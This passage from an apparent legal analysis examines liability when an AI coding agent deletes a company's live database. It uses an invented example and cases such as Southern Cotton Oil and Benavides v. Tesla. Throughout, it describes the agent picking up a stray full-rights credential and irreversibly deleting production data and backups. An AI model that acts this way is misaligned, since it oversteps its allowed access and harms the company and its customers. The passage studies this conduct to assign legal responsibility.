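Gabison and Xian apply it to a company's original choice of an AI agent. They point out that an agent may suit one task and not another, so a company could be careful in choosing an agent to write tests and careless in letting it maintain the database. They think that if the agent passes part of the work to other agents, a claim about its choice of those agents is more likely to be one of negligent supervision. This seems right, since the company never picked those agents and could only have limited or watched what the first one did.

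A company can investigate an agent more thoroughly than a job applicant. It can read the model developer's safety report, and it can run the agent on a copy of its systems with a harmless credential left within reach, to see whether the agent uses it. But the results go out of date faster than a reference does, because the agent maker can replace the model overnight. A company that tested the old model may then know little about the one it is running.

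Missouri's version of the doctrine assumes an employment relationship, and Powell found that the state's courts seemed to require intentional or criminal misconduct by the employee. Section 213 of the older Restatement of Agency is broader. It covers an employer's careless use of "improper persons or instrumentalities" in risky work, so the claimant needn't decide whether an AI agent is a person or an instrumentality. A claim of that kind is really one of ordinary negligence, and the comparison with hiring mainly helps to show what a careful company would have checked. Most companies would do quite well on that test, because they can easily defend choosing a leading agent, as PocketOS might have done. They are more often careless about what they let the agent access.

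### When admitting liability removes the claim

Customers who could prove every element might still be unable to present the claim. In many states, courts dismiss a negligent entrustment or hiring claim once the employer admits that it is responsible for its employee's conduct under *respondeat superior*.

Powell describes the leading Missouri case, *McHaffie v. Bunch* (1995). A drunk driver crossed a motorway's central strip and collided with a lorry, injuring her own passenger. The jury put the damages at $5,258,000. It assigned 10% of the blame to the lorry driver's carelessness and another 10%, or about $526,000, to his employer's carelessness in hiring him. The employer had already admitted that the driver was acting within the scope of his job, and the Missouri Supreme Court held that the hiring claim should not have gone to the jury. The claim could not add to the employer's liability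 for the driver, but it allowed in evidence that might turn the jury against the employer.

The California Supreme Court reached the same result in *Diaz v. Carcamo* (2011). A car collided with a lorry, spun over the divider and severely injured a woman driving the other way. The jury assigned 45% of the blame to the car's driver, 20% to the lorry driver and 35% to the lorry driver's employer for carelessly hiring and keeping him. He had been in another accident 16 days before, and the one former employer that replied to the company's enquiries had given him a very negative reference. The court held that the jury should not have considered his hiring and retention, because the employer had offered to admit vicarious liability. It reasoned that an employer's careless choice of driver does no harm unless the driver then drives carelessly. The employer should therefore bear the driver's share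 of the blame, but not a second share for choosing him.

Employers give up little by making this admission. Ribaudo, in a comment in the Saint Louis University Law Journal, observes that trucking companies typically make it because their drivers are almost always acting within the scope of employment. A company is in the same position if its engineer was doing company work with an AI agent it required. The admission might keep the jury from hearing about the lack of training and the test database that the engineer wiped last month.

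The rule has several exceptions. Missouri allows both claims when the employer might owe punitive damages that the employee wouldn't, which is how the UPS driver's cocaine use came before the jury. In *LeClaire v. Commercial Siding* (1992), an Arkansas court notes that a claimant may pursue both when the employer generally denies liability. In *Dodging Diaz* (2025), Rudorfer and Vespermann, two lawyers who represent injured people, complain that defendants have relied on the California decision "time and time again", but also report keeping a negligent supervision claim alive in one of their own cases. The *Diaz* court cited decisions from Georgia and Illinois for support, but the supreme courts of those states have since abandoned the rule, in 2020 and 2022 respectively.

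The most useful exception for a deletion case is in a footnote to *Diaz*. The California Supreme Court accepted that an employer might be liable for negligence independent of its employee's, for example if it gave the driver a defective vehicle. A company that leaves a full-rights credential within an agent's reach is much more like an employer that sends out a lorry with bad brakes than one that hires a bad driver, because the danger exists however competent the engineer is. Customers should therefore plead the exposed credential as a separate act of negligence, not as part of a claim that the engineer was poorly trained. If they rely on the training alone and the jury decides that the engineer acted reasonably, their claim against the company fails too.

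The rule would affect how much the customers can recover less than it affects how much people injured in these crashes can. California makes each negligent defendant liable for all of a claimant's economic damages and divides only noneconomic damages, such as those for pain and suffering, by percentage of fault. If the customers can recover their financial losses at all, they can collect the full amount from the company based on the engineer's carelessness alone.

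### Why the employer can't use it for its own loss

When the company gives an employee an agent, it is the supplier. Negligent entrustment makes a supplier liable to the people it endangers, so the company cannot use the doctrine to recover its own $2 million loss. Proving that the engineer was unfit would only show that the company had chosen badly.

The company might instead present itself as the unfit user and sue the agent maker. This claim has some basis, since section 390 includes harm to the user, and the Missouri Court of Appeals considered in *Hays v. Royer* (2012) whether a person entrusted with a thing could sue whoever entrusted it. But the company would have to prove that it was too inexperienced to have the agent and that the agent maker knew this. The agent maker would then use the same evidence to show that the company was at fault for running the agent anyway, and any remaining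 damages would still be subject to the contract's cap.

The company could also accuse the engineer of entrusting its credential to the agent. That claim has all the problems of treating an agent as a person, and the company doesn't need it, because an employee already owes the employer a duty of reasonable care.

In the invented example, entrustment probably adds nothing to the customers' claim for $1 million. Nothing suggests that the company knew the engineer was unfit or that the agent maker knew the company was unfit, and the agent can't be the person entrusted with the credential. In a state that follows *McHaffie* or *Diaz*, the company could remove a claim about the engineer's training by admitting vicarious liability for any negligence by the engineer. The exposed credential would remain as evidence of the company's own negligence. The company can't use negligent entrustment to recover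 any of its own $2 million.

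## Southern Cotton Oil v. Anderson: is an agent a dangerous instrumentality?

Negligent entrustment fails in the invented example mainly because nobody can show that the company knew its engineer was unfit. Florida's dangerous instrumentality doctrine requires no such proof. It makes the owner of a dangerous machine liable for its negligent use by anyone the owner allowed to operate it, even if the owner had every reason to trust that person. The Florida courts first applied the doctrine to cars in a case where a cashier had borrowed his employer's car.

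### The cashier's errand

The Southern Cotton Oil Company let its cashier, Barrow, drive a company car into Pensacola each day to do the banking, arrange shipping and have lunch. He also often used it to take a young woman to work, and the local manager knew. One day he drove to her house, took on an extra errand for her, and on the way hit Louis Anderson, who was riding a motorcycle. A jury awarded Anderson $7,500.

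The company admitted that Barrow had driven carelessly but denied that it was liable for his driving. Its argument was reasonable because Barrow, like the Wyoming carpenter who drove to the bank with his pay cheque, was not doing his employer's work. The Florida Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the award by three votes to two in *S. Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920). The majority wrote that the company, by giving Barrow the car, had "put it in the servant's power to mismanage it" and was liable for his negligence as long as he had the car with its permission.

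The majority had to explain why this applied to cars and not to every tool an employer hands out. It quoted a Mississippi court's observation that an axe or a scythe can be just as deadly, but that no court would make an employer pay merely for supplying one. Cars belonged with locomotives and trams, which are dangerous in ordinary use, although a car in a garage is almost harmless. The majority noted that yearly car deaths in Chicago had risen from 5 in 1905 to 420 in 1919, and that the legislature already required registration, good brakes and licensed chauffeurs. Justice Ellis, dissenting, thought only the legislature should create any new liability of this kind.

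Anderson did not have to show that Barrow was acting within the scope of his employment, as *respondeat superior* would have required. Nor did he have to show that the company knew or should have known Barrow was a dangerous driver, as negligent entrustment would have required under section 390 of the Restatement. Justice Polston, dissenting in *Rippy v. Shepard* (2012), a later Florida case, added that the owner stays liable even when the operator disobeys the owner's restrictions, unless the disobedience amounts to theft or conversion. The owner need not be at fault, but the claimant must still prove that the operator was careless.

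### Golf carts, a tractor and a loader

In *Meister v. Fisher* (1984), a golfer drove a rented cart into the back of another and injured Mildred Meister, who had just got out of it. She sued the country club that had rented out the carts. The Florida Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that the doctrine covered golf carts, even off public roads, and that renting the cart out didn't release the owner from liability. That liability rested on the idea that the owner of something with "the capability of causing death or destruction" should answer for its misuse by anyone who has the owner's consent, whether or not that person is an employee.

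The majority in *Rippy* then extended the doctrine to a farm tractor, reasoning that tractors are heavy and powerful and often work beside roads. It also repeated that the doctrine's financial purpose is to make sure somebody can pay for "the carnage on our roads", and that the person who hands over the machine is in the best position to arrange that. Polston replied that the doctrine had become arbitrary, because lower courts had applied it to a forklift that didn't meet the statutory definition of a motor vehicle but not to a trailer that did.

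The facts of *Newton v. Caterpillar Financial Services Corporation* (2018) are the most useful for thinking about software, because the owner was a finance company with no part in the work. It had leased a loader to Charles Cram, who was clearing a private lot with a contractor, Anthony Newton. Cram asked Newton to climb into a trailer and pack down the debris, then dropped a tree stump into it while Newton was still inside, severing his middle finger. The court held, again by four votes to three, that the loader was a dangerous instrumentality, and ordered judgment for Newton against the finance company.

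According to the Florida Second District Court of Appeal, the company's expert calculated that this model of loader injured one bystander for every 1,102 years of continuous operation. The Florida Supreme Court ruled the other way. It was more impressed that the loader weighed 8,000 pounds and could lift 2,300 pounds above a person's head. The maker of an AI agent in Florida therefore couldn't rely only on statistics showing that deletions are rare.

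Within a year, the legislature responded to *Newton* with a 2019 bill protecting firms that lease out such equipment, according to a Florida Senate analysis. If the lease requires the customer to carry insurance, the customer's failure to maintain it doesn't make the lessor liable. The House passed the bill 83 to 32, according to its records, and the governor approved it.

### Applying the factors to an agent

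Whether something is a dangerous instrumentality is a question of law in Florida, so a judge would decide it. An appeal court's answer could cover every coding agent in the state. *Newton* has the fullest list of factors for deciding the question. None is decisive, and judges may rely on "common knowledge and common experience" for each.

| Factor | What counted for cars, carts, tractors and loaders | An agent holding a production credential |
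|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | A primary factor: all were self-propelled machines | No |
| Use near the public | Roads, golf courses, lots beside streets | Not physically, though it works where customers' records are kept |
| Power to harm | Weight, speed and design; the capacity to kill or maim | Severe financial harm, but seldom any danger to a person's body |
| Accident record | Deaths and injuries, compared with other machines | Many reported deletions, but no reliable rate |
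| Regulation | Registration, licences, brakes, lights | Very little that applies to the person running it |

The analogy between an agent and a car works best for control and power. The company decides whether an agent runs on its systems and which credentials it can reach, much as a car's owner decides who gets the keys. An agent with no access to live data is like a car in the garage, so the question is whether the agent and its credential together are a dangerous instrumentality. The two can do enormous damage quickly, as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS showed. The doctrine's financial purpose also fits, because a company can insure against damage its agents cause.

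All four decisions concerned people hurt by heavy machines, and an agent that deletes booking records doesn't physically injure anyone. An agent that could change drug doses in a hospital's system would be much closer to the loader. A customer's lawyer would point out that *Meister* refers to "death or destruction" and that deleting a database is destruction, but the judges were thinking of bodies and physical property. The doctrine also developed to protect people who can't choose which vehicles they meet on the road, whereas the company's customers chose to give it their data, though they had no say in who or what would have access to it.

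Regulation also suggests that an agent is not a dangerous instrumentality. The *Anderson* majority treated the rules for drivers as proof that the legislature thought cars dangerous. The nearest equivalents for AI are laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to disclose how they guard against catastrophic misuse. But nobody needs a licence to run a coding agent. A defendant could plausibly compare an agent to a scythe, a tool in daily use that does harm when used carelessly.

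Another difficulty is that the doctrine requires a careless operator, and there is none if the engineer took reasonable care. According to Shiner Law Group's *Florida Case Law Updates*, a Florida statute treats an automated driving system, not the person in the car, as the vehicle's legal operator, though no reported Florida decision has yet applied this to an injury claim over a fully autonomous vehicle. No similar statute covers coding agents.

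### Who owns the agent

A company that subscribes to a coding agent doesn't own it, although most of the discussion so far has assumed that the employer is the owner. The agent maker owns it and supplies it for a fee, like the country club with its golf carts. Applied literally, the doctrine would let the company's customers claim from the agent maker because the company's engineer was careless, without showing that the maker had done anything wrong. That would be far more valuable to them than another claim against the company.

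Customers are unlikely to succeed with such a claim in Florida. The state's Supreme Court recently read the dangerous instrumentality doctrine narrowly even for cars, so it probably won't extend it to software. In *Emerson v. Lambert* (2023), a young man driving the family car left a motorcyclist quadriplegic. The court tied the doctrine closely to ownership and refused to extend it to his mother, who used the car most but didn't hold the title. The motorcyclist could therefore collect only $600,000 from the parents, the father's statutory maximum, on a judgment of $18.9 million. The court also noted that Congress has barred states from making car rental companies pay for their customers' driving, and that Florida is the only state that holds car owners liable through this doctrine.

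### Two older ideas that sound similar

Lawyers sometimes cite the dangerous instrumentality cases alongside an older line about inherently dangerous goods. In *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852), a New York dealer sold a jar of belladonna, a poison, labelled as dandelion extract. It passed through a druggist to Mary Ann Thomas, who became seriously ill. Sellers then generally owed care only to their own buyers, but the court made an exception for goods that put life in danger. Over the next sixty years, judges disagreed about which goods qualified. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Judge Cardozo extended the duty to anything that would foreseeably endanger people if carelessly made. Buick therefore had to compensate a man injured when a defective wheel collapsed, even though he had bought the car from a dealer.

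Thomas and MacPherson had to prove that the seller or manufacturer was careless, whereas nothing was wrong with the car that hit Anderson. *MacPherson* is the better precedent for customers who have no contract with the agent maker, but it also concerned the danger of bodily injury. EU product liability law, discussed with *Delta v. CrowdStrike*, covers some lost data.

The other idea is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes these as unusual activities that carry a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care. Blasting with dynamite is the standard example.

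| Rule | Who pays | Whose carelessness the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| *Respondeat superior* | The employer | The employee's, within the scope of employment |
| Negligent entrustment | The supplier | The supplier's and usually the user's |
| Dangerous instrumentality | The owner | The operator's |
| Inherently dangerous goods | The manufacturer or seller | The manufacturer's or seller's |
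| Abnormally dangerous activity | Whoever carries it on | Nobody's |

Running a coding agent doesn't fit this last category well. Coding agents are now very common, and under the Restatement (Third) of Torts an activity in common usage can't be abnormally dangerous, as Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Courts have also generally refused to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them, which would protect the agent's maker.

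### Whether negligence is enough

The lawyer Donald Hawthorne argues in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk of agents harming third parties, AI companies and users must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework. Customers harmed by a careful company's agent may have no negligence claim against anyone.

Some scholars would impose liability in that situation. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, proposes making whoever hosts a model and whoever uses it jointly liable for the harm. Judges and juries would no longer have to use cutting-edge research to decide what counts as reasonable care, and AI companies would have a stronger reason to improve their safeguards. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the ultrahazardous doctrine for risks of physical harm, not financial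 loss or data theft. *Just Strict Liability* argues on moral grounds that people fail those around them when they hand a task requiring care to a machine that can't perceive or act as a human would. On this view, they have failed even if the handover was reasonable, and they should compensate those people for the results.

Strict liability would also affect how much a company uses agents. In negligence cases, courts consider whether the company took care on each run, but seldom whether it needed so many runs. A company that had to pay for every accident would have a reason to drop a weekly quota that produces pointless runs.

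Ramakrishnan replies that under strict liability a developer pays for all the harm its model causes but receives only part of the benefit the model brings to others, so it would make the model refuse too often. An agent maker might block every deletion, including the thousands a day that programmers want. Supporters of strict liability suggest that governments could subsidise the benefits, but Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could design a subsidy precise enough to reward the right behaviour. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, adds that AI activities carry very different risks, and Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, expect different harms to need different rules.

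For deleted data, the reply is stronger than the case for strict liability because ordinary precautions work so well. On the invented figures for PocketOS, narrower credentials and separate backups cut the expected loss from $60,000 a year to $1,500. Negligence law already gives a company good reason to take these precautions, so strict liability would mainly decide who bears the remaining loss. That loss rises to $15,000 a year if the company narrows its credentials but can justify having no separate backups. This is a real cost to leave with customers, but a contract or an insurance policy could deal with it.

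A more serious weakness of negligence is that it's hard to prove, because customers can't easily discover what an agent maker did wrong. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness when a model clearly performs less safely than people can legitimately expect. Anat Lior similarly told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining its data. An agent that deletes a live database during a routine task looks like such a case, although the maker could answer that the customer had disabled the prompts. Ramakrishnan would also allow claims for economic injury when a model's conduct closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. If courts accepted that taking a stray credential and destroying records qualified, customers could overcome their main obstacle to suing vendors.

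Legislatures could impose strict liability directly, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill, wouldn't help after a single deletion. It covers only developers of the most powerful models, and it counts property damage only when the total exceeds $1 billion over twelve months. Passing that threshold would take 334 losses of $3 million, and a court would first have to accept that deleted data is damaged property.

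In the invented example, a Florida court would probably refuse to call the agent a dangerous instrumentality. Even if it did call it one, the customers would gain little against the company, which is already liable for an engineer's negligence at work. They might gain a claim for their $1 million against the agent maker as owner, but no court has extended the doctrine to such a claim. The company couldn't use the doctrine to recover its own $2 million, because it protects other people from a careless operator, and the operator here was the company's employee. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities wouldn't help the customers or the company under current law, because coding agents are common and the loss was financial.

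## Benavides v. Tesla: dividing fault between a human supervisor and the maker of an automated system

Unless a rule makes someone pay regardless of fault, a jury has to divide the blame between the engineer who should have been watching the agent and the firm that made it. No jury appears to have done this for a deleted database, but in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami did it for a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot system had been steering. It assigned 67% of the blame to the inattentive driver and 33% to Tesla. The judgment against Tesla still came to about $243 million, and Tesla has appealed.

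### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S toward a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot combines cruise control with automatic steering inside the lane, and the driver is supposed to supervise it. It limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that type of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and went 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

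McGee admitted to the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He later agreed that an attentive driver would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about eleven seconds at 62 miles an hour.

Other facts were worse for Tesla. Judge Beth Bloom's pretrial ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), records that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and didn't brake. In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had shut off 23 times because he wasn't paying attention. He often got it back by pulling over and shifting into park and out again. Autopilot had already shut off once on the fatal drive, and he was one warning chime away from a second shutoff. Tesla's systems had recorded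 all of this, but Tesla hadn't given him any extra training or significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

### Why the driver's fault didn't clear Tesla

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla for selling a defective product. They argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot from working on roads it wasn't designed for, monitored the driver more closely, and made the car warn or brake when it detected an obstacle. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

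Tesla replied that McGee was the only legal cause of the crash. It had good evidence, much of it from the plaintiffs' experts. Those experts conceded that an attentive driver would have avoided the crash and that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid it in the last five seconds. They also conceded that he might have groped for his phone in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers also run that stop sign without driver assistance.

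Bloom let the case go to a jury anyway. Under Florida law, conduct can be a legal cause of an injury even if it is not the only or main cause. The plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent, and McGee had testified that he thought of it as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, though he knew driving was his job. Bloom dismissed two other claims, for a manufacturing defect and for negligent misrepresentation.

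"User error" is a better defence for a maker than for an employer, as the Kiro disruption showed. Tesla used it in *Benavides* and persuaded the jury to put most of the blame on McGee, but not all of it.

### The percentages and the money

Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* puts the whole verdict at $329 million. Of this, $200 million was punitive damages, meant to punish, and $129 million was compensation. Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation:

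0.33 × $129 million = $42.6 million.

According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), $23.1 million of the verdict was for Angulo and $19.5 million was for the estate. Only Tesla was liable for the punitive damages, so the jury's division of fault didn't reduce them.

Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that McGee had settled with the plaintiffs and wasn't a defendant. The jury could still assign him a percentage of the fault, and Tesla doesn't have to pay his share. His 67% came to about $86 million, far more than most drivers could pay.

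The $200 million in punitive damages is a poor guide to a case about deleted data, because punitive damages require much worse conduct than ordinary carelessness. Losing a company's booking records falls far short of Florida's test for manufacturers, which requires "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter", as quoted in Tesla's motion to overturn the verdict (Tesla, 2025).

Bloom denied the motion in a decision that became public on 20 February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On 9 July the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That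 limit would reduce them to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. It may still overturn the 33% allocation of fault.

### The duty to watch, and the duty to expect that people won't

Courts told people to watch their machines long before Autopilot. On 18 July 1947, an American army fighter was flying over Wauseon, Ohio, at 220 miles an hour under what the court called "robot control". It collided with a small plane, killing its pilot, 23-year-old Walter Hyde, and his 18-year-old passenger, Joanne Kyle. The army pilot testified that he had looked in every direction every 15 seconds and had never seen the other plane. He said he didn't know he had hit one until he returned to base.

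In *Brouse v. United States*, Judge Freed (1949) found the pilot negligent and held that anyone in charge of a plane under robot control has an "unavoidable" duty to keep "a proper and constant lookout". The government had to pay just under $20,000 in all, including $2,800 for the small plane. At 220 miles an hour, a plane covers nearly a mile in 15 seconds, so the pilot could have missed a good deal even if he did exactly what he described. An engineer who checks on an agent every few minutes could miss even more, since the agent at PocketOS took only nine seconds to delete the company's data.

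The plaintiffs in *Brouse* sued only the government, and nobody asked whether the maker of the automatic pilot should have designed it differently. *Benavides* adds a duty on the maker. Under one of Florida's tests, a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary buyers expect, both in its intended use and in careless uses that the maker could reasonably foresee. Inattention is foreseeable, so the maker has to consider that people will sometimes look away when a machine does most of the work well. It doesn't have to prevent every accident.

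Neither duty excuses a breach of the other. McGee's failure to watch was just as careless even though Tesla could have expected it, and Tesla couldn't rely on him to watch when it had records of him repeatedly failing to do so.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with three other trade associations, objects to this result. It argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that braking for hazards outside the lane might have made cars stop for phantom ones and caused other collisions. It also argues that makers will add fewer safety features if adding one makes them liable for leaving out others. This is a fair objection to the braking theory. It is weaker against the complaint that Autopilot worked on unsuitable roads, because the plaintiffs had evidence that Cadillac's rival system already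 did not work on them. It also doesn't explain why a driver could get Autopilot back for the 24th time by shifting into park.

The objection is even weaker for the maker of a coding agent. The agent can wait hours for an answer with almost no harm, whereas a car at 62 miles an hour can't stop and wait for its driver to look up, and braking suddenly is itself dangerous. Designing for an inattentive supervisor is therefore much easier for an agent maker than it was for Tesla, at least if the agent stops only before actions that nobody can undo.

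### Approving without reading

An engineer who clicks "approve" without reading has neglected the duty in *Brouse*. The log will be strong evidence against the engineer, because it will show that a person saw the delete command and allowed it. But it may also help the engineer if it shows, for example, 400 approvals in an hour. That is an average of nine seconds each, and a jury may question the judgment of whoever expected the engineer to supervise at that pace.

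Agent makers can hardly call such clicking unforeseeable, because Anthropic's published figures on approval prompts suggest that it is common. A maker may also know about particular accounts, much as Tesla knew about McGee. If a maker can see from its records that an engineer has approved every command for a month within a second of seeing it, it has reason to try a safeguard other than another prompt.

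Turning the prompts off is more like McGee pressing the accelerator, because the engineer overrides a check but leaves the agent running, just as McGee overrode the speed limit but left the steering on. This helps the agent maker more than careless clicking does, since the maker can point to the moment when the engineer deliberately chose to remove the check. But Tesla made much the same argument, telling the court that McGee had overridden the car's safety features, and the jury still gave it a third of the blame. The agent maker's position then depends on which safeguards it left in place for people who switch the prompts off. If it left none, even for deleting a live database, the design relies on close supervision from people who have just shown that they don't want to provide it.

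### When a warning moves the blame

An adequate warning shifts fault to the person who ignores it, but much of what makers call a warning doesn't qualify. In Florida, an adequate warning has to make the danger apparent. Each time McGee turned on the automatic steering, the car displayed a message to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida treated this message as closer to an instruction than a warning, because it didn't mention what could happen if he disobeyed.

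Most approval prompts would do badly on this test. One that only displays a long command leaves the engineer to work out the danger. A prompt stating that the command will permanently delete the live database and its backups is a real warning, and an engineer who approves it would have very little defense. Both kinds are more useful than Tesla's message in one respect, because the agent does nothing until somebody answers, whereas the car kept moving whatever McGee did.

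Warnings in a manual help the maker less. Tesla's owner's manual mentioned serious injury and death and restricted automatic steering to highways and similar roads, but McGee never read it. In Florida, that usually defeats a claim that a warning was inadequate, because better wording wouldn't have reached him. Bloom let this claim continue because the plaintiffs' expert said the manual, which was available only on the car's touchscreen, was hard to access. If a warning is hard to find, the maker may be partly to blame when the customer doesn't read it. An agent maker whose only warning about deletions is on page 40 of its documentation should expect plaintiffs to make the same argument.

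Makers don't have to warn of obvious dangers, and Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom said the question was instead whether it was obviously dangerous to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. For an agent, the question would be whether it is obviously dangerous to rely on it not to delete live data. A professional engineer in late 2026 would struggle to deny that it is, so a claim about missing warnings is probably weaker for the invented company than it was for Angulo. A claim about design doesn't have this weakness, because an engineer who knows of a danger can still approve a dangerous action out of habit.

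Marketing can shift blame back to the maker. Tesla had said in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Nobody proved that McGee had seen it, but that proof wasn't needed to decide whether the danger was obvious to an ordinary driver. Tesla had also commissioned a survey in Germany in which 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought that a car with Autopilot could drive itself. Even at that rate, a maker with many thousands of customers has to expect to sell to people who believe this.

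This problem is worse for agent makers because people buy agents so that they don't have to watch the work. An engineer who has to read every command loses much of the time the agent saves. A maker that advertises overnight runs and guardrails against destructive commands would have difficulty arguing to a jury that the customer should have been reading along. The advertising is less persuasive evidence when the customer is a software company, because such a company knows not to take advertisements at face value.

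### How people divide blame between a person and a machine

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge invented crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. When only one of the two made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too lenient with carmakers, and suggested that federal safety rules might work better.

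The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already called this pattern a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they only partly controlled, as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

The *Benavides* percentages fit the experimental finding, since both the driver and the car failed and the driver got two thirds of the blame. But one verdict proves little, and the same jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The jurors also heard a full trial, including evidence about Tesla's marketing and McGee's record, whereas the experiment's participants read only a short description. If a jury hears only that an engineer turned off the prompts and an agent deleted the data, it will probably blame the engineer, so a claimant suing the agent's maker should also present evidence of what the maker knew about people who turn off prompts.

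### The arithmetic of shares

States use different rules to calculate damages from percentages of fault, so the same percentages can lead to different awards. Suppose a jury also blames the cloud host for the invented company's $2 million loss, because the host deleted the data immediately although it would have delayed the same request on its website. The jury assigns 35% of the fault to the company for the exposed credential, 15% to the engineer, 30% to the agent maker and 20% to the host. The engineer's share counts against the company as the employer, bringing the company's total to 50%.

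| State's rule | Company's side at 50% | Company's side at 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the award in proportion (California, New York) | $1,000,000 | $980,000 |
| No award above 50% (Texas, Illinois) | $1,000,000 | Nothing |
| No award at 50% or more (Georgia, Colorado) | Nothing | Nothing |
| No award for a claimant with any fault (Virginia, Maryland) | Nothing | Nothing |

In Texas, one percentage point of fault can change the company's recovery by nearly a million dollars. Since 2023, Florida has also barred most negligence claimants who bear more than half the blame from recovering. Wisconsin is stricter than the table suggests because it compares the claimant's fault with each defendant's separately. The company's 50% share exceeds both the agent maker's 30% and the host's 20%, so the company would recover nothing in Wisconsin.

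*Benavides* is therefore less encouraging for the company than for its customers. Angulo was a bystander with no share of the blame. According to Marquette Law School, most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. A driver with 67% of the blame would collect nothing in most states. The company is in the driver's position because it ran the agent. Its customers are in Angulo's position, except that they lost records and money instead of suffering physical injuries.

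If the company can recover its $1 million, the liability rule determines how much it can collect from each defendant. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the agent maker owes $600,000 and the host $400,000. Under joint and several liability, the company can collect the whole $1 million from either defendant. A defendant that has paid more than its share can then claim the excess from the other, which lawyers call contribution. An agent maker that paid the full $1 million could claim $400,000 from the host.

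The difference matters most when a defendant can't pay. If the host is bankrupt, the company recovers $600,000 under several liability, while joint and several liability makes the agent maker pay the host's $400,000 as well. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law that few states have adopted, divides the missing amount among everyone else at fault, including the claimant, in proportion to their fault. The company's side has 50% of the fault and the agent maker 30%, so the company absorbs $250,000 of the missing $400,000 and the agent maker pays the other $150,000, bringing the company's recovery to $750,000.

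Settlements need care for the same reason. McGee had already settled when Tesla blamed him at trial, and the jury assigned him 67% of the fault. If the company settles with the agent maker for a small sum and then sues the host, the host will blame the agent maker, which will no longer be there to defend itself.

Several liability could also hurt the customers, who otherwise have a simple claim against the company for their whole $1 million. On the same percentages, the company and its engineer would owe them only $500,000 for negligence. The customers would have to seek the rest from the agent maker and the host, and the economic loss rule may block both claims. They would do better to sue for breach of contract if the company promised to keep their data safe, since courts don't usually divide contract damages by percentage of fault. Under joint and several liability, the customers can collect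 everything from the company. The company can then seek contribution from the vendors, but usually only if the vendors were also liable to the customers, so the economic loss rule may block that claim too.

In the invented example, the engineer had a duty to watch the agent but turned off the prompts, which were the easiest way to do so. The agent maker could still be at fault if it could expect customers to turn off the prompts and left no check on irreversible commands. Under the division of fault above, the company could recover at most half of its $2 million before any contract cap, and in some states nothing. The customers could collect their full $1 million from the company in negligence where liability is joint, but perhaps only $500,000 where it is several.

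## Delta v. CrowdStrike: gross negligence, lost data and contract caps

An agent maker that bears 30% of the blame for a $2 million loss owes $600,000, but the invented company's contract caps that at $60,000. A customer can sometimes get past such a cap by proving gross negligence, a much more serious lack of care than ordinary negligence. Delta is trying to do this against CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm whose faulty update stopped the airline's flights in July 2024. The dispute didn't involve an AI agent, but Delta, like the invented company, lost far more than its contract obliges the software vendor to pay.

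### The update that stopped the flights

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one fault can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers an update with such a fault. In a complaint filed that October, Delta Air Lines alleged that the version of Falcon certified by Microsoft had 20 data fields and that the update added a 21st. Falcon then tried to read memory it wasn't allowed to access. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand, one at a time.

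More than eight million computers crashed worldwide, and Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Delta estimated that the outage cost it $550 million in lost revenue and added expenses, less $50 million saved on fuel (Stempel, 2025, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*).

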